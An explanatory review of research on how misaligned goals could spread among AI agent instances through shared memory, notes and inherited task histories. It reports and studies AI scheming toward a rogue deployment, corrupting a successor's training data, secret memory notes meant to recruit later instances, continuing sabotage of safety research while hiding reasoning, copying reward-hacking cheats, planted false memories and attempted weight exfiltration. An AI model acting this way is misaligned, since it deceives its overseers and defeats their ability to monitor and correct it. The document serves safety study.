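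Only one copy of a model has to succeed in starting a rogue deployment, and the others may then be willing to help. Probably either all copies of the same model are scheming or none are, so a company that relies on 100,000 copies could have 100,000 potential collaborators, although they would still need some way to coordinate. Shlegeris contrasted this with Google, where he thinks spies probably make up less than 1% of the staff, so a colleague who checks a spy's work is probably honest.

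Some kinds of sabotage might also take only a few actions. The most convincing example Shlegeris has heard is an AI corrupting the data used to train its successor to make the successor misaligned. Greenblatt adds that a few bad actions could be enough in an urgent military operation, such as a war fought with AI-controlled robots, though he expects such operations to be a small part of how people use AI.

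A reader of Greenblatt's analysis pointed out that harm requiring few actions can still take a long time to happen. An AI could produce a batch of corrupted training data in one task, but the developer would have until the next training run to find it. That time would help the developer much less if a rogue deployment already controlled the machines used to check the data.

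## How writable memory lets a rare goal persist and spread

Without external memory, a bad aim ends with the session in which it arose. Suppose a model runs a million sessions a year, and in one of every 100,000 the instance adopts an aim its developer would reject. The developer should expect about ten bad sessions a year, and none of them makes another more likely.

With writable memory, the sessions are no longer independent. If a bad session leaves a note, a later one may begin with the same aim in its context. The number of bad sessions then depends on both how often the aim arises by itself and how well it spreads. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen argues that such spread is the most plausible way for current models to end up working consistently against their developers, though still quite unlikely.

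### How a rare goal begins

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen discusses how the first bad session could arise in models that mainly want to do well on whatever their training and tests measure. Such models usually want something modest and immediate, but one instance might adopt a more ambitious aim partway through its work. This could happen by chance, or because a very ambitious assignment gives the instance a reason to seek large effects on its surroundings. It could also happen when an instance that has covered up one fault finds it has more and more to hide. A model that learned to seek reward might notice that nobody is rewarding it any longer and start to reflect on what it wants instead. Mallen considers the outcome of such reflection highly unpredictable.

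The aim can be rare enough to escape testing and still be almost certain to appear in use. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use a standard formula for the chance of at least one case. If there are M independent opportunities, each with probability p, it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

If p is one in 100,000, a developer who runs 10,000 test sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing the aim at least once. Over a million real sessions, the chance that it appears at least once is above 99.99%.

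Testing may do worse than this if the tests never recreate the situation that triggers the aim. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that common methods of reducing misalignment can leave a model that looks repaired but is still misaligned in particular contexts.

### The note about AI welfare

Mallen made the argument about memory in a 2025 essay for Redwood Research. Its example is an AI that, in some contexts, objects to how its developer handles AI welfare (the interests that AIs themselves might have). The objection usually leads to little. An instance might replace some of the meaningless filler text that the system processes with something it considers more pleasant, and do nothing more.

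Occasionally, though, an instance writes a prominent note about AI welfare in a memory bank that people cannot read. It wants later instances to be more inclined to improve AI welfare, and it keeps the note secret because it expects the company to refuse on grounds of cost. Later instances find the note while looking for something else. Some come to share the concern, and a passing objection may grow into a lasting goal. That goal might eventually be strong enough to motivate taking power over the company, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data for future models.

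Mallen acknowledges the AI's motives in this story might be justifiable. The developer has a problem either way, because the model rarely acted on the objection in testing and now often does, though its weights have not changed.

The least obvious step is that a later instance reads the note and changes its behaviour. Herd (2025) explains in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* how this can happen without an apparent change of values. People and AIs pursue their goals according to what they believe about the world, so a new belief can change what they do even when the goal stays the same. Herd gives the example of a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An AI that aims to be helpful and harmless to people might similarly conclude that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and store that conclusion. It would then apply its core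 values very differently in every session that retrieved the conclusion.

Most of what an agent stores is routine. Herd's example of a typical useful memory is the folder where a certain kind of report belongs. Ideally, agents would learn such things but nothing that alters their aims, but Herd thinks the two are hard to separate neatly. An agent may need to draw general conclusions about its work, and some of these will affect what it considers important.

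Herd also expects an agent that reflects on its stored conclusions to make them more consistent, a process the post calls "value crystallization". This could help alignment if a model with mostly good values settles into them more firmly, or harm it if an odd early conclusion shapes everything that follows. Herd finds the result hard to predict and says it could depend heavily on the order in which the agent learns things.

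When Herd wrote the post in April 2025, agents were not yet competent enough to direct their own learning, and Herd knew of none with the long-term memory it describes. Some coding agents now take their own notes by default, which is a partial step towards that kind of memory.

### Why long-term goals might spread best

According to Mallen's selection argument, the goals that spread might be the dangerous ones. An instance that wants only a high score on its current task gains nothing from the goals of instances that start after the task ends, so it has no reason to leave them a note. An instance that wants to change how its company treats AIs over several years cannot succeed in one session, so it needs later instances to want the same thing. Mallen therefore calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky", and thinks they are somewhat likely to win out over short-term ones when both compete for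 influence through memory.

The argument applies to a wide range of goals, since almost any large project benefits from more workers. Later instances may not need to adopt the goal themselves. Mallen suggests that an ambitious instance could use an unreadable memory bank to promise rewards to instances that care only about their own results. Those instances would help if they believed the ambitious one might win.

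This idea predates agents with memory. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?*, asked how memes, ideas that spread by being copied, might behave among advanced AIs. In one scenario from the discussion, the first few AIs carried ordinary human ideas and seemed perfectly aligned, but once many more were in use, different ideas flourished because AIs were a different environment from humans. A commenter pointed out that the theory needs a population in which memes can mutate, reproduce and face selection. Instances that read and write the same memory would form such a population.

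An aim can also spread without any instance intending it. An agent may continue a bad pattern it finds in a shared codebase, just as it would continue a good one, and leave another example for the next agent. Mallen cites a case in which a chance trait spread during use: Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, a post by a researcher working with staff of the UK AI Security Institute, attributes the episode to the large amount of toxic material on X, so it is not a clear example of one instance influencing another.

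Mallen expects developers to deal with much of the accidental spread as part of their normal work, because memories that make agents behave oddly are a nuisance and developers would notice them through oversight. Deliberate spread may be harder to stop, since an instance trying to preserve its goal will try to evade countermeasures.

Either kind can be gradual or sudden. In a gradual case, each instance might strengthen a remark about AI welfare only slightly, and a reviewer comparing one week's notes with the next might see nothing worth reporting. In a sudden case, a single entry in a file that every new session loads could change many sessions at about the same time. This might be easier to notice, but the sessions could also do more before anyone reacted.

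The gradual case is particularly hard to test before release. A developer can test the model on a memory bank of invented entries, but the real bank will contain the entries that survived months of rewriting by instances that had read earlier versions. Mallen doubts that a developer could reproduce such a long chain of causes, even with enough money to build a bank of the same size.

### An illustration with numbers

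A simple branching model shows how much depends on catching notes early. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Each affected session leaves one note, which k later sessions would read, and each reader adopts the goal with probability q. Staff or automated checks remove a share d of the notes before any later session reads them. The average number of new cases that each case produces is then

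R = k × q × (1 − d)

If R is below 1, each round of cases is smaller than the one before. Starting from S initial cases, the total is S + SR + SR² and so on, which adds up to

total cases = S / (1 − R)

Suppose each bad session leaves a note, 20 later sessions read it, and a tenth of them adopt its goal. If nobody monitors the memory, each case leads to two more on average, so R is 2. The ten bad sessions from the opening example would then lead to 20 new cases in the first round, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth. If checks catch 60% of the notes, R falls to 0.8 and there are about 50 cases in all, including the original ten.

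| Share of notes caught before anyone reads them | R | Total from ten initial cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Keeps multiplying |
| 40% | 1.2 | Keeps multiplying, more slowly |
| 55% | 0.9 | About 100 |
| 60% | 0.8 | About 50 |
| 90% | 0.2 | About 12 or 13 |

With these numbers, the checks have to catch more than half of the notes to keep the problem small. They can still miss many, but near that threshold a modest decline in their quality makes a large difference.

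If better training halves the initial cases from ten to five while R stays at 0.8, the total also halves, to about 25. If R is 2, the five cases become ten after one round, so the training delays the spread by only one round. Training that made instances less likely to adopt a goal from a note would help more, because it would lower q and therefore R.

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent published a more general version. In the simplest case, their R is the number of times an affected session passes its state to another before it recovers or someone isolates it, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts the behaviour. A session that recovers sooner therefore has fewer chances to affect others. Likewise, a note that two sessions read each day has 20 readers after ten days. If notes expire after four days, each has only eight readers, and R falls to 0.8 even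 if nobody checks the notes.

The illustration treats all notes and readers as alike. In practice, one note may be in a file that every session loads while another is in a folder that nobody opens. *EVOMAL* (2026) uses a similar branching model for skills, which are reusable procedures that coding agents write for themselves. It too assumes constant rates and little competition among affected skills for an agent's attention. In the outbreaks that *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes, a few agents did most of the spreading, and R fell as fewer unaffected agents remained.

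Even when R is 2, a single initial case has about an 18% chance of dying out if the instances that read its notes decide independently. They probably don't, because they run on the same weights, so most of them may respond to a given note in the same way. A developer could then see many harmless notes disappear and learn little about the one that will spread.

The formula also ignores how people and models respond to what they find. Staff who discover one bad note will probably search for others, so d could rise sharply after the first success. A later session may also reject a goal or warn others about it. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one such case. Mallen suggests, however, that instances may attempt to spread an aim mainly when they have a good opportunity. If so, the share of notes that checks catch in ordinary conditions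 would overstate the share they catch when an instance has such an opportunity.

The number of cases also doesn't measure the harm, because one affected session that can edit the company's training data may do more harm than thousands that answer customers' questions. An instance might pass a note along without acting on it, and checks that looked only for bad actions would miss that instance.

Wu and colleagues warn that R has to be estimated for a particular deployment and cannot be inferred from a test of how one agent responds to another's bad example. Mallen proposes an experiment that would come closer to estimating it. Researchers usually test safeguards by letting a red team (people who play the attacker) control everything the AI does. In Mallen's experiment, the red team would control only a small and perhaps random fraction of the AI's actions and would have to cause a safety failure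 elsewhere, which it could do only if the bad aim spread.

### An objection to the selection argument

A commenter on Mallen's 2025 essay questioned whether memory would favour long-term goals at all. Training also selects among possible aims, and does so more intensely than the informal competition between notes. The commenter therefore thought that if training had not produced a model that seeks power, this competition was very unlikely to. In the commenter's view, the faults most likely to spread are those that training already tends to produce, so developers should expect notes encouraging careless work and cheating on tests before notes encouraging a takeover. The commenter conceded that the argument is weaker if a developer tries very hard to prevent scheming during training and does nothing about it afterwards.

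Mallen replied that the dangerous goal could come from an unusually ambitious task or from an instance's reflection on its situation, even if the goal is neither simple nor easy to find. The developer will assign more unusually ambitious tasks as it automates more of its work.

The commenter then asked why such a goal would beat less ambitious ones once it had arisen. Selection over long periods is slow. If entries survive by proving useful on six-month projects, there are only two rounds of selection a year, compared with 365 if they compete on daily tasks. Entries that spread quickly for short-term reasons should therefore crowd out entries that serve long-term goals. An instance with long-term aims could imitate the successful short-term entries, but the commenter thought this no more natural than a model deliberately gaming its training.

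Mallen answered that almost nothing an instance does in training has consequences after the exercise ends, apart from its effect on the weights. In deployment, however, later instances will continue the project, so an instance that cares about the project has an obvious reason to protect its influence over them. Mallen also argued that most models that seek high scores would not start out caring about how well their ideas spread. The first instance to exploit the memory might be one with long-term plans, and its aim might then persist because the instance was trying to preserve it.

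The commenter accepted that thinking about distant consequences comes more naturally in deployment, but still doubted that readable notes would turn current models into schemers, because the weights stay the same and pull each new instance back towards the character the developer trained. The commenter did not expect anyone to find a text that overcame that pull, even with a much more hostile search than would occur naturally. Mallen agreed that a model that was not scheming after training was less likely to start because of memory, but did not think this made memory a smaller risk than training.

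Later experiments give some support to each side. Das and colleagues showed that agents with ordinary instructions sometimes carry out a harmful goal they find in notes, so a text can change what an instance does without changing the weights. However, they had prompted the first agent to be misaligned, and carrying out one inherited instruction is much less than scheming. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred ideas to spread among agents, including advocacy for AI welfare. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, which fits the commenter's view that the competition between notes is relatively gentle.

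The objection is therefore strongest for current models with readable notes. It is weaker when one instance adopts a long-term goal for an unusual reason and tries to preserve it, because that goal does not have to emerge from many rounds of selection. The commenter also agreed that other kinds of memory could make the outlook worse, but thought it hard to predict how models would behave with memory designs that did not yet exist.

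### Text, vectors and retraining

The kind of memory affects whether staff can understand an entry, find the sessions it influenced and undo the damage. Plain text is best for all three. A reviewer can read a note about AI welfare and delete it. If the system logs what each session loads, the reviewer can also find every session that loaded the note.

Reading the note may not show whether it is harmful, though, because an instruction to avoid a certain procedure could record a lesson from experience or serve a hidden aim. Das and colleagues found that an automated reader reduced the spread of bad goals but missed many of the subtler notes. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* adds that misleading entries can influence an agent long after the session in which they were written, which makes their effects harder to trace.

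Vector memory can be nearly as easy to trace, since a log can still record which entry a session retrieved. But if the entry is a set of the model's internal activations with no original text behind it, a reviewer has nothing to read. In the branching model, d would then depend on indirect signs of trouble. Mallen suggests watching how often instances refer to an entry, or looking for entries that change instances' behaviour in worrying ways. These methods could reveal an entry that spreads quickly, but only after it has reached some instances.

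Retraining makes a bad aim much harder to trace. In the discussion under Herd's post, people tried to work out how ChatGPT remembered earlier conversations, and one participant noted that it recalled a fact from another session either clearly or not at all. This suggested that the system looked up stored text, because a model retrained on the conversations would have recalled them more vaguely and mixed traces of many sessions together. For the same reason, an investigator could not easily identify the conversation that had given a retrained model a bad aim. Every later session would also be affected, because it would use the altered weights.

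Cost has discouraged companies from retraining a model for each user. Another participant explained that a separately tuned model would have to stay on particular machines, whereas companies save money by sending each request to any idle machine. Retraining a model for a large organisation might be more economical. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features Engram, a start-up that wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model has as much knowledge of the company as an employee who has worked there for several years.

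Mallen's 2026 piece on risk reports describes shared text as a channel through which misalignment can already spread, and treats vector memory and continual retraining as speculative future channels. Memory may therefore become harder to read than it is now.

### What the defences cost

This problem should be easier to reverse than misalignment that was present from the start. The original weights are mostly sound, so deleting the memory, or returning to the weights from before the retraining, should restore a mostly sound model. But the reset must cover every place where the goal is stored. Clearing the notes does not remove a comment in the code or a message in the company chat, and one reader of Mallen's essay asked whether an AI might use people as its memory between sessions.

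Resetting also removes what the agent has learned. Herd compares an agent without memory to a person who cannot form new memories, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn to recognise common errors. A supervisor would have to write every exception into the instructions. An AI without memory also has to solve the same problem again each time, which uses more computing power, and it may fail on the second attempt. The loss is greatest on long projects, where a developer most wants to use agents and where Mallen thinks ambitious aims are more likely to arise.

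Splitting the memory is less drastic. If 1,000 agents share one memory bank, a note can eventually reach all of them, while splitting the memory into ten banks of 100 agents would confine it to 100. The note could still spread as fast as before within its bank. Agents in different banks would also have to learn the same lessons separately, and they would still be connected through any code they all worked on. Mallen expects future agents to need more shared information than current ones, partly because they will maintain large programs that other instances wrote.

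Reading the memory preserves what agents have learned, but it takes money and staff time. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* says there is some hope because an aim can spread only through channels that a developer could in principle observe. But it argues that developers probably won't observe them all, because that would be extremely expensive and could conflict with privacy and security. For example, customers may not want a developer's staff to read notes about their business. Repeating the full alignment audit throughout a deployment would also take staff time, and the people who could do it may already be working on the next model.

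Using the model to check itself would take fewer resources. Mallen suggests running a second copy that reviews the agent's actions but has no access to its memories, so a bad note cannot influence both copies. The second copy might miss an action that only someone who knows the history would recognise as bad. It would also use more computing power than a check that could reuse the agent's calculations.

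Alternatively, the developer could regularly ask the agent whether its memory contains signs of a spreading aim. Mallen thinks that this, together with continued audits and a reviewer without memory, might remove much of the risk with little loss of usefulness. The agent's report is most trustworthy early on, though, because an instance that reads the note about AI welfare and agrees with it may decide not to mention it.

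## What experiments show about drift and inherited misbehaviour

For a goal to spread through memory, a later instance has to read something and act differently because of it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that this happens, but they measure different kinds of change. An agent can lose track of its goal during a long task and respond to other pressures instead. It can copy a bad example because the example works or seems to be allowed. It can also adopt a goal that it keeps pursuing in new tasks after the example is gone. Mallen's story about AI welfare depends on this last kind of change.

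A researcher could tell these apart by removing the example, giving the agent a different task and watching what it does, but few of the studies do this.

### Drift within a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave each agent a goal in its standing instructions and then exposed it to pressure to pursue something else. Every model drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel. As the context grew, models became more inclined to repeat patterns in it, and they drifted more. An agent that had made a few wrong choices may therefore have treated them as the pattern to follow.

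Menon and colleagues ran the same kind of test on newer models in their simulated hedge fund, where making a profit conflicts with lowering emissions. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift.

The newer models did worse when they inherited another agent's history. The researchers had each newer model continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, although neither had drifted in its own runs. Models that reason before they answer resisted better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

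An agent that knows its goal but pursues it badly has not clearly changed its aims. Another version of the test told the agent to make low-emission investments during a first phase and then return to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten more steps before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. The drift formula gives an agent with half its budget in each kind of stock a score of 0.5, however well it understands the goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered the whole budget and the same models had corrected their holdings in other tests, but it could also be poor execution. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero.

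Even a model's own earlier work can outweigh its current instructions. The researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also good at switching. The models that failed had not been shown a bad example, since their own earlier choices had been correct at the time.

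How reliably a model puts its developer's or operator's instructions above a user's does not by itself explain these results. When a user's message directly contradicted the standing instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B followed them the next most often, yet it was among the models most easily led to drift. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually obeyed the user, but they resisted drift better than Qwen in several other tests.

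The takeover experiment used a single drifted history and ten runs for each model, and most models' results varied a lot from run to run. The newest model tested dates from 2025. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. The agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and administrators' messages pushed it to treat the sickest first. The score measures only distance from the assigned goal, so it counts treating the sickest first as drift, even though that is arguably better behaviour.

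Coding agents can also drift towards values that many people would endorse. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that agents increasingly broke rules in their instructions when something in their surroundings appealed to a safety-related value such as privacy or security. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed its rules strictly until it came under this pressure. GPT-5 mini drifted the most towards such values, though it had been one of the steadiest models in the trading simulation, so resistance to drift in one setting is weak evidence that a model will resist it in another.

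### Continuing sabotage that is already under way

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether a model that inherits half-finished sabotage of AI safety research will complete it, which would be more serious than a trading agent inheriting the wrong stocks. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company, with no human involvement during the task. In some scenarios, the research would threaten the model's continued operation.

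AISI first checked whether models would start sabotage on their own. It tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no cases. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but people who read them concluded that the judge was wrong.

For the continuation test, a separate model wrote realistic records of sabotage attempts, including the reasoning behind them. AISI cut these records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as the history of its task. The tested model could expose and correct the earlier work or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

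These rates apply only once something else has started the sabotage, which could happen in a company where one model takes over a task from another. UK AISI also suggests that models which continue misaligned work may be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but says this relationship is unclear.

Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. In cases where the inherited history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model actively continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's private reasoning did not match what it told the user 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why, but the model may have been copying the deceptive style of the history as well as its actions. That would be less worrying than a plan of its own, but it could still mislead the people relying on its work.

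A researcher working with AISI staff announced a broader test in 2026. It will cover several ways misbehaviour can pass between agents, including compaction summaries, memory files, shared code, messages and web pages. In early results, models also sometimes continued misaligned work, but the announcement did not include rates.

### Whether models notice that the history is artificial

The continuation test uses prefilling, which means giving the model text it did not write as if it had. If the model notices, its behaviour may show little about what it would do with a genuine history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice, using harmless preferences such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They asked the model each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions it always answered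 the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn of the conversation.

When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. Wang and colleagues report this as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted text the model identifies and the share of its own text it recognises. At the 35% rate, balanced accuracy is (35 + 100) / 2, or 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most effective questioning, the model identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

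A model can also return to its usual answer without identifying the text as foreign. Opus 4.5 did this in about a quarter of the cases where the researchers had tampered with its reasoning or an earlier turn. When they tampered with the start of its reply, it often recognised the text as foreign but went along with it. So asking a model whether its history is genuine is not enough to find out whether the tampering affected it.

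The researchers also tried misaligned histories, which are closer to AISI's test. Opus 4.5 said 88% of them were not its own work. The researchers had no genuine examples of the model behaving that badly for comparison, so it might have disowned real misbehaviour just as often. In ordinary coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Models also relied on superficial clues. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

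All four models in AISI's study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, which could bias the results in either direction. Opus 4.7 may have refused to continue partly because it recognised a test, and Mythos Preview may sometimes have continued because it treated the history as a role to play. Their rates of 0% and 7% are good evidence that the two models respond differently to the same kind of material, but weaker evidence of how often either would continue real sabotage.

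### False data and planted memories

In other experiments, researchers give an agent false information without changing its goal. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, replayed conversations between ten investors and a financial adviser, with each of seven models acting as the adviser for 23 turns. The agent could look up market data and news, and it kept a small memory of the investor's goals and risk tolerance. The researchers ran each conversation once with accurate data and once with false data.

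With accurate data, the agents recommended at least one product that was too risky for the client in 46% to 78% of turns, depending on the model. These rates were high partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from. With false data, they rose to between 65% and 93%. The usual measure of the recommendations' quality barely changed, so a company that tracked only that measure would not have noticed a problem. No agent questioned whether its data was reliable in any of 1,563 turns with false data.

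The unsuitable recommendations came mainly from the false data, not the agents' memory. They increased at the first turn with false data, before anything false could have built up in memory. In one comparison, false data produced unsuitable advice in 95% of turns when the memory stayed clean and in 93% when the memory could also change. False memory alone changed which products the agents recommended, and in what order, about half as much as the full set of false information did. The agents were trying to help their clients throughout, so this "drift" differs from the loss of a goal that Menon and colleagues studied.

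Memory matters more if someone plants a false entry in it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether hostile material could make an assistant that keeps notes about its users record something untrue about a user, and whether the assistant would retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. One invented memory concerned the brand of drinks the user preferred. Others were meant to change how an agent used its tools.

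GPT-5.5 stored the false memories in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories intended to change an agent's actions. Once an agent retrieved such a memory, it took the intended action in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. The researchers usually tested each stage separately. When every stage had to succeed and a separate program managed the memory, the false memory had the intended effect in 41% to 74% of conversational tests and in up to 66% of tests where an agent's task was related to the memory.

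An automated search had selected the hostile material for its effectiveness, so a stray remark in an ordinary document would probably do much less. The assistants also had little reason to doubt the information about the user in their own memory. An assistant that acts on a false record of the user's preferences is pursuing its original goal with bad information, much like the financial advisers. The result shows that stored text can control behaviour long after its source is gone, but not that the text gave the assistant a new aim.

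### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that share work can influence one another even when no outside attacker has planted a memory. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each session once for every round in which it submitted work. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

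Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited changing the tests, bypassing them, or writing code that treated their inputs as special cases. An agent could stay honest by submitting a correct program and accepting the failure, or by stopping to report that the test was wrong. It cheated if it got past that test anyway, for instance with code that gave the wrong answer whenever it recognised the test's input.

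Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of four or 16 that shared a record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and did not receive it.

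Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The teams had produced these cheats themselves, so agents were not randomly assigned to see one. Vaid therefore ran further experiments that planted a cheat in some records, and the results were similar for several models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
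|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and it never cheated. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. The model was probably able to cheat, since it understood the fault well enough to report it every time.

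Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both acts as permission and supplies a method that works. In support of the permission explanation, agents were far more likely to copy a cheat when the record labelled it accepted than when it was labelled rejected or had no label. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Many agents also mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning does not always reveal why a model acted. In the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid found internal activity that partly resembled the model's response to explicit permission. The resemblance was somewhat stronger with the accepted label, but the uncertainty ranges of the two measurements overlapped.

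Permission cannot fully explain the copying, because most agents still copied a cheat that the record labelled rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats copied the approach. The reviewer would have kept almost every cheat out of a developer's finished product, but the rejected cheats still influenced other agents through the shared record. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected cheats would help.

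In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Studies that plant invented examples may therefore underestimate how readily agents learn from one another's real work.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating, but timing mattered. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat. In a separate experiment without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to two. It also mattered where the warning appeared. A note above an honest agent's code in the shared record only reduced the number of cheaters from 81 to 78 out of 84.

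To test whether one agent's cheating could spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents did honest work, and the system did not label any submission as accepted. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents kept it to 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

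This spread occurred on only one of the two problems that Vaid used in the networks. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though the model and the kind of network were the same. An estimate of how fast misbehaviour spreads in the branching model, if based on one task, could therefore be badly wrong for another.

Vaid notes that the first cheat was planted in most of the experiments and that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The accepted cheats were also directly useful for the task at hand, and agents might copy such a shortcut much more readily than a note about a distant political aim.

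Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating can also pass from weaker models to stronger ones. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, to produce coding agents that cheated. Agents based on small open models then led stronger commercial models to cheat. The cheating also led the system to send more tasks to agents that cheated. Vaid reports that in this study Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the good behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5 may not extend to other Claude models or other settings.

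### Whether the behaviour outlasts the example

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When this problem followed in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The experience had carried over to a new task, but the earlier cheat was still in the agents' context.

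In a further experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the difference had disappeared, so an agent's ordinary notes passed on little of its willingness to cheat. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a more lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or training data.

An agent can pass on much more through its notes when it intends to. Das and colleagues tested this in 20 scenarios with 11 models. The first agent had a misaligned goal that it could not achieve in its own session, for instance because it lacked permission. The second agent had the first agent's memory, ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, but was able to carry out the goal. It did so in 58% of runs when the researchers had stated the goal explicitly in the first agent's instructions, and in 18% when they had described only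 the first agent's values and personality. In the same pairs of sessions without a misaligned first agent, the harmful action never occurred.

With an explicit goal, the rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both figures depend on how well an automated search could find instructions that made each model misbehave, so they are an unreliable guide to which model is safer. Because the search was looking for such instructions, the rates also do not indicate how often such goals would arise in ordinary use.

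A stronger model sometimes acted on a weaker model's notes more often than on its own. In one scenario, the agent's goal was to copy its weights to an outside computer, using a tool that only appeared to work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in one of eight runs after reading notes by a misaligned version of itself, and in five of eight after reading notes by GPT-5 Mini. In most of the model pairs that showed this pattern, the stronger model nearly always acted on the goal when the researchers wrote it directly into memory, which suggests that it was less likely to write an effective note than to act on one.

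Das and colleagues also inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, for ten combinations of model and scenario. In eight of these, the sessions added a lot of new material to the memory, and in five of the eight the goal remained almost as effective as before. The intervening agents could add entries but not delete them, which made it easier for the goal to persist. The goal failed to persist in the three most harmful scenarios. In two of them, an agent in a later session recognised the note as suspicious, and in the third the note seems to have been buried under other entries.

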